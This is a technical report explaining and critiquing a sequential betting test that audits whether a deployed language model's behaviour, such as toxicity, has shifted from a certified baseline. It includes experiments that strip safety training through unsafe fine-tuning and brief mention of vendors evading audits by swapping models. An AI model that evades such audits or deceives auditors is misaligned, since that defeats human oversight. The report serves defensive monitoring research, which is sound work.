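# An Anytime-Valid Test for Detecting Behavioral Shift in Language Models

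## The auditing problem and why repeated testing needs special statistics

Behavioral shift auditing checks whether a language model still behaves as it did when someone evaluated and accepted it. Models rarely stay fixed after approval. Developers fine-tune them, which means training them further on new data, and providers alter the version that customers use. Either step can unintentionally change a model's behavior. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless training data can make a model less safe. Repeating the full evaluation after every change would show whether behavior had shifted, but is slow and expensive. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper statistical test that compares the two versions' answers and can warn that a full evaluation is due.

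The paper has several versions with the same title. Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented the earliest at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. It addressed the risk that a dishonest vendor might swap in a well-behaved model during an audit. A longer preprint followed in October 2024. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) published the final conference version at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, and the preprint was revised again in June 2025.

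The conference text describes two situations. In an internal audit, a company keeps fine-tuning a released model to improve it on certain tasks and wants to learn quickly of any drastic change, particularly in areas unrelated to the update. In an external audit, a regulator has certified a model and fears that the deployed version will come to differ from the certified one, either through ordinary updates or deliberately. The regulator cannot inspect the model's parameters and can only send prompts and receive answers through an API, as customers do. That fear has some basis, since Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that providers may quietly serve altered variants to save money. The regulator may want to allow no change at all, whereas the company will probably tolerate small changes.

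### Scores, distributions and the two hypotheses

Both auditors need a behavior scoring function B, which takes a prompt and the model's answer and returns a behavior score between 0 (the behavior is absent) and 1 (it is fully present). For toxicity, Richter and colleagues use Perspective API, a machine learning tool from Jigsaw that rates how harmful a text is. A score of 0.3 means roughly that 30% of readers would find the text toxic. Auditors could also measure other behaviors, such as translation quality or gender bias, if someone can write a function to score them.

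A single score tells an auditor very little, because prompts differ and a model picks its words partly at random. The comparison therefore concerns the whole spread of scores. Draw a prompt at random from some population of prompts, let the model answer, score the answer, and repeat: the scores follow what Richter and colleagues call the behavior distribution. Write M for the baseline model, the one that passed its evaluation, and P for its behavior distribution. Write M′ for the audited model and P′ for its distribution. With D as a measure of distance between distributions and ε as the tolerance, the largest distance that the auditor accepts as no shift, the test decides between a null hypothesis and an alternative:

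H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε

H₁: D(P, P′) > ε

Under H₀, the distributions of the two models' scores differ by at most ε, the largest difference the auditor will tolerate, and under H₁ they differ by more. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact test, in which any detectable difference counts. Both hypotheses are only about scores on a given population of prompts, so H₀ would still hold if a provider replaced M with an entirely different model that produced the same distribution of toxicity scores on those prompts.

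Two models can have the same average toxicity even if only one of them ever produces a highly toxic answer. For example, one model might score 0.1 on every answer, while another scores 0 on nine answers out of ten and 1 on the tenth. Comparing variances as well would distinguish these two models, but it doesn't work in general. Richter and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution and a Poisson distribution, which describes counts. Both have mean 1 and variance 1, and they suppose that any value below 0 is unsafe. (Real behavior scores are never negative, so the example is only illustrative.) The Poisson distribution has no probability below 0, while the normal distribution has about 16% (the paper gives roughly 18%, which is slightly too high). Comparing means and variances would miss this difference in the tails, which may be all that matters for safety.

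A test of H₀ can make two kinds of error. It can signal a shift when H₀ is true, and the probability of this is the false alarm rate, or Type I error rate. The auditor chooses a ceiling for this rate, called α, often 5%. The test can also miss a real shift. Power is the probability of signaling a shift when there is one. A test that never signals has a false alarm rate of zero but no power, so an auditor wants as much power as possible while keeping the false alarm rate at or below α.

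### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

In a conventional test, the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand. The auditor collects, say, 1,000 pairs of answers, measures the difference between them, and rejects H₀ if the result exceeds a threshold that it would exceed only 5% of the time under H₀. This 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test of the complete sample.

A test with a fixed sample size is poorly suited to monitoring a deployed model. Answers arrive one at a time and each costs money, so an auditor would like to stop early when a shift is obvious and continue when the evidence is only suggestive. The auditor also can't easily choose a sample size in advance, because the right number depends on the unknown size of the shift. Xie (2026) similarly observes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that people query deployed models repeatedly, and that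 guarantees designed for a single look may not hold under such use.

The tempting shortcut is to run the conventional test after every batch and stop as soon as it comes out significant. Medical statisticians worked out the cost of this decades ago, because doctors running a trial want to look at the results while patients are still enrolling. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the probability of at least one false alarm when two treatments are in fact equally good and the investigators apply a 5% test at evenly spaced points:

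| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

These figures are for normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, but Pocock reports broadly similar figures for other outcomes and patterns of testing. An auditor who sends 2,000 prompts and tests after every 100 would test 20 times, and would wrongly detect a change in about one in four audits of an unchanged model.

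Each additional look at the data is another chance for a false positive. The false positive rate after 20 looks is 25% rather than much higher because successive looks share most of their data, but it approaches 100% as the looks continue. Under H₀, the measured difference divided by its standard error keeps fluctuating as data come in, and it eventually crosses any fixed threshold. In 1954 the statistician Francis Anscombe called testing repeatedly until a result is significant "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and researchers still do it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

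Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look at the data. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the level for each look must be 0.0158 with five planned looks, 0.0106 with ten, and 0.0075 with twenty. He applied the five-look rule to a lymphoma trial of two drug combinations. The fifth analysis gave a p-value below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so he considered the result interesting but inconclusive, although it would have been significant in a single test.

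This remedy is hard to apply to an audit because someone must decide the number of looks in advance. The organizers of a cancer trial can do this because the trial ends and they meet on a schedule. A regulator who plans to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market can't know how many looks there will be. The regulator needs an anytime-valid test, one whose false alarm rate stays at or below α no matter how often anyone inspects the data or when they decide to stop.

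### Testing by betting

The test of Richter and colleagues gets this property by measuring evidence as winnings from a bet. Shafer (2019) explains the idea in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*. A skeptic bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the skeptic wins a lot of money, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

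The skeptic starts with 1 unit of money. Before each observation, the skeptic chooses how much each possible outcome will pay per unit staked. Any payoffs are allowed if they are never negative and their expected value under H₀ is at most 1. The betting score is the factor by which the observed outcome multiplies the stake. The skeptic stakes everything on each bet, so wealth after t rounds is the product of the scores, W_t = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_t.

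In a toy audit, both models answer each prompt, and a skeptic bets against the claim that the audited model is an unchanged copy of the baseline. If the claim is true, the audited model's answer has a 50% chance of being the more toxic of the two, with ties settled by a coin toss. Each bet multiplies the skeptic's wealth by 1.5 if the audited model's answer is more toxic and by 0.5 if it is not. The expected multiplier under the claim is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the skeptic starts with a wealth of 1 and wins eight of the first ten bets, wealth is then 1.5⁸ × 0.5², or about 6.4. If the audited model is more toxic on three prompts out of four, wealth grows by about 14% per prompt in the long run and typically reaches 20 within two or three dozen prompts. If nothing has changed, wins and losses are about equally common in the long run, and each pair multiplies wealth by 0.75,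 so wealth shrinks toward zero.

Shafer points out that a conventional 5% test is also a bet, though a crude one. The skeptic stakes 1 unit and receives 20 if the result lands in the 5% rejection region and nothing otherwise. In a long audit, a single loss leaves the skeptic with no money to continue betting. Less extreme bets let the skeptic continue after a loss and measure the strength of the evidence along the way.

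Statisticians call a payoff of this kind an e-variable, which is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that H₀ allows. In an audit, H₀ covers many pairs of behavior distributions, and the auditor does not know which pair is the real one, so the bet must be fair or unfavorable under all of them.

The guarantee comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. If H₀ is true, the probability that the skeptic's wealth ever reaches 1/α, at any point in an unlimited sequence of bets, is at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20 units. To prove this, suppose the skeptic stops on first reaching 1/α, or after n rounds if that has not happened. No stopping rule can turn a fair or unfavorable game into a favorable one, so expected wealth on stopping is at most 1. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if the skeptic reached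 the threshold, so expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the threshold within n rounds. That probability is therefore at most α. Because the bound is the same for every n, it also holds with no limit on the number of rounds.

This removes the problem of repeated checks. The auditor can check wealth after every prompt because Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm across all the checks together. The auditor doesn't have to choose the number of checks or a stopping rule in advance. If the budget runs out when wealth is at 12 units, the auditor can find more money next month and continue from 12.

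The argument depends on how fairness over time is defined, and Richter and colleagues define it a little carelessly. They require an e-process, the sequential counterpart of an e-variable, to have expected wealth of at most 1 at every fixed time t. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain in *E-values as statistical evidence* that this is too weak, because someone could wait and stop when the value happened to be large. Suppose an auditor makes the all-or-nothing bet afresh every day, on new prompts and with a new unit, and records only that day's payoff. The payoff is 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is exactly 1 each day. Yet an auditor who waits for the first 20 is certain to see one eventually, which is the problem of repeated looks again. A true e-process has expected value at most 1 at every stopping time, meaning under every rule that uses only the data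 seen so far to decide whether to stop. A running product qualifies if each betting score has expected value at most 1 given everything that came before it. Wealth in the audit test is a running product, so the loose definition does no harm if the scores meet this condition.

The terms "e-value" and "e-process" are only about five years old, according to Ramdas and Wang (2024) in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, though the ideas behind them are older. Abraham Wald founded sequential testing in the 1940s, but his tests use a stopping rule fixed in advance and can end by accepting H₀. Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling later developed tests that can run forever if they never raise an alarm and that detect a real departure from H₀ with probability 1. The audit test is of this kind.

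Ville's inequality limits the chance of falsely flagging an unchanged model, however the skeptic bets, but it does not guarantee power, the chance of detecting a real change. A skeptic who always buys the constant payoff of 1 bets fairly but never gains any wealth, however much the model has changed, so Chugg and colleagues warn against treating low wealth as support for H₀. Shafer recommends choosing the payoff with the largest expected logarithm under the alternative the skeptic has in mind, because scores multiply across rounds and their logarithms therefore add. In the toy audit, this rule gives payoffs of 1.5 and 0.5 for a skeptic who expects the audited model to be the more toxic on three prompts in four. A real auditor seldom has such a definite expectation. Richter and colleagues use a small neural network to choose the bets, which it learns to do from the scores already collected.

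## How the test works, with and without a tolerance

The auditor bets using a small neural network φ, which takes one behavior score and returns a number. The auditor trains φ to return higher numbers for scores typical of the baseline model M and lower numbers for scores typical of the audited model M′. If M′ has become more toxic, a well-trained φ is positive for low toxicity scores and negative for high ones. On each new prompt, the auditor bets that φ will be larger for M's answer than for M′'s.

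### One round of the test

Richter and colleagues start with a wealth of 1 and an untrained network, then repeat these steps:

1. Send a prompt to both models and score the answers, which gives b for M and b′ for M′.
2. Compute the betting score S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), using φ as it stood before this prompt.
3. Multiply wealth by S.
4. If wealth is at least 1/α, stop and report a shift.
5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the pairs of scores collected so far and go on to the next prompt.

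Retraining means searching for the φ that maximizes the sum of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) over the past pairs, which is the network that would have produced the largest winnings on them. The tolerance ε doesn't affect this search, because subtracting the same constant from every term doesn't change which network is best. An auditor can also work in batches, multiplying the factors for all the prompts in a batch and retraining once after each batch. The network has a few fully connected layers, and Richter and colleagues train it for at most 100 passes through the data each time.

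As a made-up example, suppose that ε is 0 and that φ(b) = 0.1 and φ(b′) = −0.1 on some prompt. The factor is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so wealth rises by 20%. With the two values swapped, the factor is 0.8. If the auditor wins 57.5% of such bets, the natural logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.01 per prompt on average. An alarm at α = 0.05 requires a wealth of 20, whose logarithm is about 3, so it takes about 300 prompts. A tolerance reduces this growth by exactly ε per prompt. With ε = 0.0038, the smallest tolerance in Richter and colleagues' toxicity experiments, growth falls to about 0.0062 and the alarm takes about 480 prompts.

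Step 2 uses the old network because a bet is only fair if the auditor places it before seeing the outcome. If the auditor first retrained φ on the current pair, a flexible network could return 0.4 for whichever score came from M and −0.4 for the one from M′, which would multiply the wealth by 1.8 on every prompt where the scores differed. Six such prompts would raise the wealth to 34 and set off an alarm, even if M′ were an exact copy of M.

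The outputs of φ must also stay between −q and q, for some q below 1/2. The difference φ(b) − φ(b′) is then always greater than −1, so the factor is always positive. With q = 0.4, for example, the factor (before dividing by exp(ε)) lies between 0.2 and 1.8. Ville's inequality would no longer apply if the factor could be negative, and a single factor of zero would leave the auditor's wealth at zero for the rest of the test. A suitable activation function on the network's last layer keeps the outputs within the limit.

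### What was new in the audit test

When ε = 0, the divisor exp(ε) is 1 and the procedure is DAVT, a test that Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2024) had already published in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*. DAVT can be used in many settings to test whether two kinds of data have the same distribution, including whether an image classifier responds differently to images that an attacker has altered. In earlier betting tests, the statistician separately chose a function to compare the two samples and a fraction of wealth to stake on it. Pandeva and colleagues use one network for both and train it directly to make wealth grow. When the network's output is close to zero, the bet is in effect small.

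Richter and colleagues applied this test to language models' behavior scores and added the tolerance, which required a new divisor, exp(ε), and a corresponding measure of distance.

The network lets the auditor find differences that a comparison of averages would miss. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, bet directly on the difference between two scores, without a network, to detect whether a stream of texts comes from a machine. Their test would not separate the two models described earlier that both average 0.1, one by always scoring 0.1 and the other by scoring 1 on one answer in ten and 0 on the rest. A flexible network can separate them by returning 0.4 at a score of 0.1 and −0.4 at scores of 0 and 1, so that the auditor wins every bet.

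The choice of network affects how many prompts the auditor needs. In an appendix to the DAVT preprint, Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023) report an experiment on artificial data. When they cut the hidden layers of their network from 30 units to 10, all the tests they compared needed about twice as many samples to reach full power.

### Neural net distance and the false alarm bound

Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two behavior distributions by how well a network could separate them. Let Φ be the class of networks that the auditor might use, all with outputs between −q and q. The neural net distance is

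D(P, P′) = sup over φ in Φ of E[φ(b) − φ(b′)],

where E denotes an average over prompts and answers, and "sup" means the largest value that any network in the class can reach or approach. The class must also contain every scaled-down or sign-flipped copy of its members, so that if φ belongs to it, so does cφ for any c from −1 to 1. This makes the distance the same in both directions and never negative.

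When scores can only be 0 or 1, the best network returns q at one score and −q at the other, so the distance is 2q times the difference between the two models' rates of scoring 1. If M gives a toxic answer to 10% of prompts and M′ to 13%, and q is 0.4, the distance is 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. It can never exceed 2q, which is 0.8 here. An auditor who halved q would halve every distance, so a tolerance only has meaning for a particular class of networks. If the class is too limited, two different distributions can be at distance 0, and then even the exact test can't tell them apart.

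The false alarm bound follows from this definition. Suppose H₀ is true, so D(P, P′) ≤ ε, and consider the moment just before the next prompt. The past data have already determined φ, which is now a fixed member of Φ, and the next prompt is a fresh draw. Then

E[S | past] = (1 + E[φ(b) − φ(b′) | past]) / exp(ε)

≤ (1 + D(P, P′)) / exp(ε)

≤ (1 + ε) / exp(ε)

≤ 1.

The first inequality holds because no network in the class can have an average difference above D(P, P′). The second is H₀ itself, and the third holds because exp(ε) is never less than 1 + ε. Expected wealth after the next prompt is therefore at most current wealth, whatever has happened so far. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α by α. The argument works for every φ in the class, so a badly trained network can reduce the test's power but can't raise the false alarm rate above α.

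The two scores for a prompt may be correlated, since a provocative prompt tends to get worse answers from both models. The bound still holds, because the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) depends only on each model's own distribution.

Richter and colleagues instead say that under H₀ the wealth so far and the next betting score are independent, and multiply the expected values of the two. This claim is too strong, because the same past data determine the wealth and train the network that sets the next bet. For instance, a lucky run of prompts can both raise the wealth and change the size of φ's bets. The conclusion still holds, because the bound above is true given any past and doesn't require independence. Pandeva and colleagues use this conditional argument for the exact test. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, also state the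 null hypothesis itself conditionally on the past, which lets them monitor data whose distribution keeps changing.

### Does the test detect every shift above the tolerance?

Richter and colleagues also describe the test as consistent, meaning that if the distance is greater than ε, the test will raise an alarm sooner or later with probability 1. Their Proposition 1 makes this depend on how well the network learns. Let g_t be the expected logarithm of the next factor, with ε already subtracted, given the data up to time t. For every pair of distributions more than ε apart, g_t must eventually be at least about 3c√(log t / t), where c is a constant that depends on q. (In the appendix they twice print this condition with the inequality reversed, but their proof uses the version in the main text.)

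The condition requires expected log growth to exceed chance variation. After t batches, the average log growth differs from its expected value by more than a fixed multiple of √(log t / t) with probability at most 2/t². If the expected value stays above a somewhat larger multiple of √(log t / t), chance variation can't offset it indefinitely, and wealth eventually passes any threshold.

For the exact test, Pandeva and colleagues call this kind of condition very mild, and a proof supports this. They prove that whenever some network has a positive average difference, some network also has positive log growth, because the auditor can bet small. If d is the difference φ(b) − φ(b′), then scaling φ down by a small factor c gives log growth of roughly c·E[d] − c²·E[d²]/2. The gain shrinks in proportion to c but the loss from volatility shrinks with c², so log growth is positive when c is small enough.

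Richter and colleagues extend this to the tolerance test in their Proposition 2, which states that

sup E[φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε] > 0 if and only if sup E[log((1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε))] > 0.

The paper says that positive log growth is possible exactly when the distance is above ε, and calls this a simple corollary of the earlier result. But when ε is above 0, the claim is true in only one direction. Positive log growth implies a distance above ε, because log(1 + d) is never greater than d. The converse fails because betting small no longer helps. Scaling φ down shrinks the winnings, while the test still subtracts the full ε on every prompt.

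An extreme case shows this. (The counterexamples here are original to this report.) Let q = 0.4, and suppose that M always scores 0 and M′ always scores 1. No two models could differ more, and their distance is 0.8. With ε = 0.7, H₁ is therefore true. The best possible network returns 0.4 at 0 and −0.4 at 1, which gives a factor of 1.8 before the division. Since exp(0.7) is about 2.014, the betting score is 1.8/2.014, or about 0.894, on every prompt. Wealth falls to about a third of its initial value after ten prompts and keeps shrinking with every further prompt.

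A tolerance of 0.7 is far larger than any auditor would choose, but the problem exists at every ε above 0. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average log growth before subtracting ε can't exceed log(1 + D(P, P′)). The auditor can profit only if this bound is more than ε, so D(P, P′) must be more than exp(ε) − 1. Because exp(ε) − 1 is always larger than ε, no network can detect a shift whose distance falls between the two. The learning condition in Proposition 1 therefore can't hold for every pair of distributions more than ε apart, however good the training is.

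For small tolerances that gap is tiny, and volatility matters much more. In the earlier example, the models M and M′ give toxic answers to 10% and 13% of prompts, with scores of 0 or 1, q = 0.4 and a distance of 0.024. If the two scores on a prompt are independent, M′ alone is toxic on 11.7% of prompts and M alone on 8.7%. On the rest the scores are equal, and the auditor neither wins nor loses before the charge. The auditor's wins only slightly outnumber the losses, so the best bet is small and its log growth is just 0.0022 per prompt. With ε = 0.0038, wealth shrinks by about 0.16% per prompt, although the distance is more than six times the tolerance. M′ would have to be toxic on about 14% of prompts, a distance of about 0.032, before the auditor could expect to make any money.

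None of this affects the false-alarm bound, because its proof doesn't use log growth. The tolerance test is valid but more lenient than its stated ε, by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are.

### A repair and better bets

The remedy is to make the charge shrink along with the bet. In place of (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), the auditor can use the factor

1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε),

where λ is a positive stake chosen from past data only. Timans and colleagues use a factor of this form to monitor whether a system's average loss stays below a limit ε, with the observed loss in place of φ(b) − φ(b′). Under H₀, the average of the bracket is at most 0 for every φ in the class, so the expected factor is at most 1 and the false alarm bound holds as before. The stake must not exceed 1/(2q + ε), or the factor could become negative. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded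 data* (2026) imposes the same two kinds of restriction on its bets: each may depend on the past but not on the current observation, and none may be large enough to make wealth negative.

If the distance is greater than ε, some network has an average difference of ε + m, where m is positive. For small λ, log growth is at least λm − λ²v, where v is the average of the squared bracket. This bound is positive whenever λ is below m/v, so the argument for the exact test works again. In the extreme case with ε = 0.7, the bracket is always 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so a stake of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.05 per prompt and an alarm after 62 prompts.

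The three versions compare as follows for the models with toxicity rates of 10% and 13%. These figures are for an auditor who already has the best network and stake, so a real audit would take longer.

| Test | Log growth per prompt | Typical prompts to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test, ε = 0 | 0.0022 | about 1,350 |
| Tolerance test, ε = 0.0038, dividing by exp(ε) | −0.0016 | wealth shrinks |
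| Repaired test, ε = 0.0038, λ = 0.15 | 0.0016 | about 1,900 |

A simpler change would be to divide by 1 + ε instead of exp(ε). This is also valid and always at least as good as the original. But it is equivalent to fixing λ at 1/(1 + ε), so the auditor still can't lower the penalty. It would solve the case with ε = 0.7, since 1.8/1.7 is greater than 1, but not the one with 10% and 13%.

The auditor would also have to change how φ is trained. The original objective favors networks with small outputs when the data are noisy, and the average difference between those outputs may be below ε even if the distance is above it. Training φ on the logarithm of the new factor, with λ and ε included, avoids this problem. An auditor who doesn't know how small λ should be can split the initial unit of wealth among several values of λ and add up the resulting wealth. Each part is a fair or unfavorable bet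 under H₀, so the total is too.

Choosing the stake well can reduce the number of prompts a test needs. Many betting tests limit the stake to half of the possible range to avoid occasional ruinous losses. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, instead use a penalty near the edges of the range, which permits larger stakes when the differences are small. For a difference Δ between two means, the standard method's bound on the expected number of observations is proportional to log(1/(Δ²α))/Δ². Chen and Wang remove the Δ² inside the logarithm under an extra condition, which holds most readily when the difference is large compared with the noise. The bound is still divided by Δ², so a shift half as large still takes about four times as many observations to detect.

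*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) addresses the early rounds, when a poorly trained comparison function often loses money. Common strategies set the stake according to how past bets turned out, but those bets relied on worse versions of the function. The paper's method instead sets the stake by leaving out each past observation in turn, refitting the function to the others, and checking how it would have done on the one left out. It also bets less while there is little evidence. On some problems this raised power by more than five percentage points over two standard strategies. The experiments used kernel methods, which take little compute to refit. Retraining a neural network once for every past prompt would take far more compute, so an auditor would need an approximation.

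## What the experiments found and how many prompts they needed

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models that had already been trained to follow instructions safely: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. To create a shift, they removed this safety training by fine-tuning each model on 50,000 instructions with unsafe responses from a dataset called BeaverTails. They saved ten copies of each model, called checkpoints, at different stages of the fine-tuning. Each audit compared one checkpoint with the original model. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 text openings for a model to continue, and Perspective API scored the continuations.

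### Detecting the loss of safety training

For each checkpoint, Richter and colleagues ran the exact test 48 times at α = 0.05, with up to 2,000 samples per run in batches of 100. A sample is one prompt that both models answer, so a full run requires generating and scoring 4,000 answers. The test raised an alarm in almost 80% of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer samples for those further from it.

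Richter and colleagues measured closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The distances were 0.001 to 0.045 for the Llama checkpoints, 0.002 to 0.059 for Mistral and 0.001 to 0.09 for Gemma. Two models' mean scores can't differ by more than this distance, so the closest Llama checkpoint had almost the same mean toxicity as the original. The network must have detected a difference in the shape of the distribution that comparing averages would have missed.

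The experiment provides much less evidence about shifts of intermediate size. After the closest checkpoint, the next distance in the plots is 0.031 for Llama, 0.04 for Mistral and 0.023 for Gemma, so evidence about small shifts comes from roughly one checkpoint per model. With 48 runs, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 90%.

The batch size limits how early an alarm can come, because the network is untrained during the first batch and can't place useful bets until the second. With batches of 100, an alarm is therefore unlikely before 200 samples, however large the shift.

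Richter and colleagues also tested the method with an unreliable scoring function. They added random Gaussian noise at three levels (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) to the toxicity scores, limited the results to the range from 0 to 1, and repeated the Llama audits. The test needed more samples as the noise increased, but detection rates eventually reached the same level as without noise. Richter and colleagues don't state whether the three levels are variances or standard deviations. The difference is large, because a variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of about 0.32, several times the models' mean toxicity.

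This result applies to the exact test and to noise that affects both models equally. Such noise tends to bring the two distributions closer together but seldom makes them identical, so the exact test can still detect a shift with more data. In a tolerance test, the same noise could bring a real shift below ε, and more data wouldn't help. The experiment also doesn't cover a scoring service that changes over time.

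### False alarms and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the two sets of answers. They ran 24 audits per model with up to 4,000 samples each. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

One false alarm in 24 runs is a rate of 4.2%, so "below 5%" means at most one alarm. Even with no alarms in 24 runs, the true rate could be as high as 12%. The experiment is therefore a check that the code works as intended, and the evidence for the 5% limit is the mathematical proof.

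When Richter and colleagues compared each of the ten Llama checkpoints with itself, nine produced no false alarms. The fourth checkpoint produced two in 24 runs, or 8%, the only result above 5%. A test with a true false alarm rate of exactly 5% would produce two or more false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. Across all ten checkpoints, there were two false alarms in 240 runs.

The researchers also compared their test with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a conventional test that measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. They ran it on all the data so far after every batch of 25 samples, which allows up to 160 tests in 4,000 samples.

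| Model | Betting test, false alarms | Repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 8.3% (2 in 24) |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% | 8.3% (2 in 24) |

Richter and colleagues conclude that repeated use inflated the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's error rate for two of the three models. Theory predicts an increase, but for Llama the difference is one alarm versus two in 24 runs, and the overall difference of one alarm versus four in 72 runs could easily be chance.

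The conventional test's false alarm rate was under 6%, much lower than the roughly 40% that Pocock's figures suggest for 160 looks. This is probably because both sets of answers came from the same prompts. Their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the two samples differ less than the independent samples that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much repeated looks can raise the false alarm rate. It also compares only false alarms. Richter and colleagues didn't measure whether another anytime-valid test would have detected the corrupted checkpoints sooner.

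### Choosing and estimating the tolerance

An auditor who wants to permit small changes must decide how large a change to allow. Richter and colleagues suggest estimating the distance caused by a change the auditor considers harmless and using that as ε. For toxicity, they changed Llama's sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, by raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and lowering the nucleus sampling cutoff from 0.9 to 0.7. They also let answers run to 250 tokens (word pieces) instead of 100, so part of the distance may come from longer answers. These changes gave ε = 0.0038.

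Nobody can search the whole class of networks to find the exact neural net distance, so Richter and colleagues train the betting network and measure how well it does. Their estimate is

D̂ = ½ (E[S_first^(1/b)] + E[S_last^(1/b)]),

where b is the batch size. S_first is the betting score for a batch when the network has trained on only one earlier batch, and S_last is the score near the end of the planned test. Taking the b-th root turns the score for a batch into a typical factor for one prompt. The average of the two terms is a rough guide to how well the network will do over the whole test.

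The printed formula must be missing a step. It averages betting factors that are close to 1, so the result should also be close to 1, but the reported distances are between 0.0038 and 0.076. Richter and colleagues presumably subtracted 1, and anyone who reuses the formula should check their released code for this step. The printed betting score also divides by exp(ε), but ε is what the auditor is trying to find, so it presumably has to be set to 0 during the estimation.

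The formula's b-th root produces a geometric mean, so subtracting 1 gives approximately the log growth per prompt, not the neural net distance. In the earlier example of two models with toxicity rates of 10% and 13%, the distance was 0.024 but the best log growth was 0.0022, so even with 1 subtracted, the formula would return less than a tenth of the distance.

The estimate also depends on how much data the network is trained on. Richter and colleagues trained it on increasingly large samples to compare Llama with its fifth and tenth corrupted checkpoints. Both estimates kept rising as the samples grew, up to the full dataset. The researchers suggest the network may be too small to capture all the differences.

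How much change a tolerance allows depends on the batch size, the planned number of samples, and the class of networks, so two auditors who both report a tolerance of 0.0038 may be allowing different amounts.

Richter and colleagues estimate ε from small samples because large ones are expensive and would give a higher ε, which would be hard to exceed in a short test with a poorly trained network. But the low estimate weakens the guarantee. If the true distance caused by the harmless change is above ε, H₀ is false for that change and the 5% limit doesn't apply. An auditor could check how much this matters by running the test many times on the harmless change, and could raise ε if alarms are too frequent.

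### Toxicity after unrelated fine-tuning

Developers are more likely to shift a model's behavior by accident than to train it on unsafe answers. To imitate an accidental shift, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five random groups of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks. One group combined program execution, part-of-speech tagging and mathematics. For comparison, they included an "uncensored" Llama, fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests.

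All five variants became more toxic on average. The variant trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic model, more toxic than the uncensored one.

They then ran the tolerance test on each variant with values of ε from 0.0038 to 0.076, the estimated distance between the original and the uncensored model. Each setting had 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples. At the lowest tolerances, the test detected all five variants in every run. Detection rates fell as ε approached each variant's estimated distance, and at higher values the test consistently raised no alarm. An audit of one of the corrupted Llama checkpoints showed a similar pattern.

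This pattern is only weak evidence of good calibration, because it follows largely from how the distances were estimated. Wealth grows only if log growth before the charge is greater than ε, and the estimated distance is roughly a log growth rate. Detection should therefore fade as ε approaches the estimate, whatever the true neural net distance is. The plots are consistent with the finding that the test can miss shifts somewhat larger than its stated tolerance.

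For one variant, the test raised three alarms in 24 runs at two values of ε above the estimated distance. Richter and colleagues count these as false alarms and give the probability of such an event as at most 8.6%. That is the probability of exactly three alarms when the true rate is 5%. The relevant probability, that of three or more alarms, is 11.6%, so the result is less surprising than they suggest. The alarms may not have been false, because the estimate is probably too low and the true distance may have been above ε.

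With ε fixed at 0.0038, the test again needed fewer samples for variants further from the original. This is the most realistic of the toxicity experiments because the fine-tuning was unrelated to toxicity. But each variant went through 2,048 training steps, and a routine update might be much smaller.

### Translation

The second behavior was translation between English and French or Spanish, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Richter and colleagues imagined a developer who wants an alarm only if translation changes by more than it would under a different style of prompt. They set ε to the estimated distance between Llama with simple prompts and Llama with few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. They then compared Llama on simple prompts with Aya-23, a model built for many languages, and repeated the experiment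 with larger versions of both.

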